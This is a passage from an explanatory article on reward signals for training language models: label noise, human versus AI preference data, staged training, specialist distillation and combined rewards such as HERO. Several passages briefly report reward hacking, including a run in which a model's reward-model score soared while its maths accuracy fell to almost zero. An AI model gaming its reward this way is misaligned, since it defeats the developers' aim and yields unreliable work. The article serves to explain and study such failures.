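Five raters cost five times as much as one. If the raters' errors were independent, adding raters would eventually bring accuracy close to 100%, but the shared error limits it to 80%.

For training a reward model, it may be better to spend a labelling budget on more comparisons than on more votes per comparison. As a rule of thumb, the value of a randomly noisy label grows with (2p − 1)², where p is the chance that it is right. If each judgement has a 73% chance of being right, three single judgements on different pairs are worth 3 × 0.46² = 0.63. A majority of three on one pair is right about 82% of the time and is worth 0.64² = 0.41. Extra votes make more sense for reference answers, because training may use each answer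 thousands of times.

*JudgmentBench* illustrates both kinds of error. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write each legal document at three intended levels of quality. In a single comparison, a lawyer preferred the document with the higher intended quality only 67% of the time. But pooling the lawyers' choices on each task gave rankings that closely matched the intended ones, with an average correlation of 0.91. For pooled rubric scores, the average correlation was only 0.15, although rubrics took more than twice as long.

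However, the better documents were usually longer. The researchers rewrote some of the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones and asked lawyers to compare them. They estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better documents was associated with length. If the lawyers were simply favouring length, collecting more votes would not correct that bias. But in legal work, extra length can reflect more thorough analysis.

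Repeated votes from one AI model are a weak check because the model can make the same mistake every time. Banerjee and colleagues had Qwen-3-32B judge each pair of answers 32 times in varying order, and on average 92% of its votes on helpfulness matched its majority verdict. They point out that this consistency doesn't show that a judge reflects human preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that AI judges' preferences can differ substantially from people's, and that the judges may be biased towards features such as a citation's year. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has more random noise and AI data has more systematic bias, so majority votes should help more with human ratings.

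### People or AI for the same money

Banerjee and colleagues compared what the same budget buys from people and from AI. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. At their prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI comparisons on general requests, including the cost of generating the conversations.

At every budget from $100 to $1,000, AI data did at least as well as any human source. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and spending more sometimes made a model worse. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, where it beat the best result from AI data for two of the three models on general requests but for none on summaries. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

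The experiment used an AI model, gpt-oss-20b, to judge which answers were better, which may have favoured models trained on AI preferences. Its judgments agreed with those of two of the researchers about as often as the two agreed with each other, but this check covered only 50 comparisons per task. The experiment also measured preference rather than factual accuracy, so it doesn't show which data would make a model more truthful.

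Human data can also be poor. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three models worse at general requests than their untrained versions. The researchers suggest that votes also reflect humour and visibility, and that forum comments differ in style from an assistant's answers.

### One signal after another

Developers often combine signals by training in stages. *Tülu 3* used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on preferences, and finally correctness rewards, a stage it named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the team first planned to call this stage "RL with Ground Truth rewards" but chose "verifiable" because a program can sometimes check an answer without a stored one, for example by running tests on code. Earlier researchers had also rewarded correct answers, but their models often got worse at other tasks.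 Lambert considers it most important that *Tülu 3* preserved performance across a broad set of tests.

For R1, DeepSeek reversed this order, doing most of the correctness training first and adding preference rewards at the end. The final stage mixed reasoning questions with general requests, using rules to check the reasoning answers and reward models to score the rest. To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only near the end of that stage.

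In either order, the later stage continues training the same model, so it can undo some of what the model learned earlier. Ending with preference training can make answers more pleasing but less accurate, and ending with correctness training can make accurate answers harder to read.

### A different signal for each kind of question

Developers can also choose the signal by question type. DeepSeek did this in R1's final stage and again in *DeepSeek-V4*, which kept rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify.

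A newer approach is to train a separate specialist for each subject and then combine the specialists into one model. Lambert reports that DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that Xiaomi used it for MiMo-V2-Flash, an open-weight model whose technical report appeared in January 2026. The combined model, called the student, writes an answer, and a specialist in the subject, called the teacher, rates every token in it. In a common version, the advantage of a token is

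log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 20%, the advantage is log 3 = +1.10, so training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 5%, the advantage is −1.39.

With this method, developers don't need to put different rewards on a common scale, because each specialist can learn from its own reward. The student also gets feedback on every token instead of once per answer. But developers have to train several models, and the student may copy a specialist's mistakes, including tricks the specialist learned from a faulty reward.

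### Several signals in one reward

The simplest way to apply two signals to the same answer is to add them:

reward = correctness + w × preference score

The weight w on the preference score determines how much approval can make up for an error. If correctness is 1 or 0 and preference scores for a question differ by at most 4 points, a right answer is guaranteed to score higher than a wrong one only when w is below 1/4. Since a reward model's scores have no natural scale, a weight that works for one question may be too large for another.

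Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested a combination called HERO, in which a verifier decides whether an answer gets a high or a low reward and a reward model makes small adjustments. For each question, the program rescales the reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1, separately for accepted and rejected answers. Calling the rescaled score s, the reward in the main experiment was

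accepted answer: 0.95 + 0.1s

rejected answer: −0.05 + 0.1s

The researchers also gave more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores varied widely. The table leaves out this weighting and compares HERO with a plain sum for four invented answers.

| Verifier | Reward model's score | Half of each, added | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 6 | 3.5 | 1.05 |
| Accepts | 2 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
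| Rejects | 9 | 4.5 | 0.05 |
| Rejects | 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

The plain sum gives the highest reward to an answer that the verifier rejected. Under HERO, accepted answers always score higher than rejected ones.

HERO can also learn from a question when the verifier rejects every answer. Under a 0/1 reward, such a question gives the policy no training signal. This helps if the verifier has wrongly rejected some right answers. On a set of hard-to-check mathematics questions, the best rule-based verifier that Tao and colleagues tested accepted only 68% of right answers, but no wrong ones. With a low cutoff, the reward model accepted 92% of right answers but also 46% of wrong ones.

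The risk is that the reward model alone determines the ranking when the verifier rejects every answer. Keeping rewards in a narrow range may do little to limit this influence, because standard GRPO divides by their standard deviation. Two rejected answers with rewards of −0.05 and +0.05 would get advantages of −1 and +1.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. The scores are average percentages of right answers.

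| Reward in training | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Rule-based verifier | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Language model as verifier | 58.1% | 62.5% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

HERO beat the rule-based verifier by 9.2 points on the hard-to-check tests, but a language model used as the verifier closed more than half of that gap. HERO's lead was smaller when the training problems were also hard to check, with HERO scoring 56.5% on those tests, compared with 53.7% for the reward model and 54.2% for the rule-based verifier.

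Adding the two signals together helped much less. The best of three weightings scored 58.7% on the easy-to-check tests, hardly better than the rules alone. Most of HERO's benefit seems to have come from ranking the rejected answers. On one hard-to-check test, ranking only the rejected answers raised accuracy from 62.2% to 68.4%, while ranking only the accepted ones raised it to 65.2%.

Training on the reward model alone also failed in one run on hard-to-check problems. The average score from the reward model rose from below 5 to above 40, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% to almost zero. HERO reduces this risk with a verifier, but the verifier must be reasonably accurate, and the researchers tested the method only on mathematics.

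Multiplying the signals is stricter. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen and colleagues multiplied correctness by the quality of the stated reasons. Their reward model therefore learns nothing from a group in which every verdict is wrong, whereas a policy trained with HERO can still learn from such a group.

### What developers disclose

Companies with closed models have described some of their methods. Anthropic has published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares two answers using a principle from a written list. OpenAI released the instructions it gave InstructGPT's annotators and explained what it believed had gone wrong with the GPT-4o update.

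Developers disclose much less about how they combine the signals. OpenAI, for example, left the weight it gave users' ratings out of its explanation. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Many in the industry see human preference data as a major competitive advantage, which gives companies a reason to keep it private.

Developers of open-weight models explain more but often withhold their data too. Lambert lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from 2025. Developers released the weights of 24 of these models, but all or most of the training data for only 10. As of 2026, no open model had come with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it.
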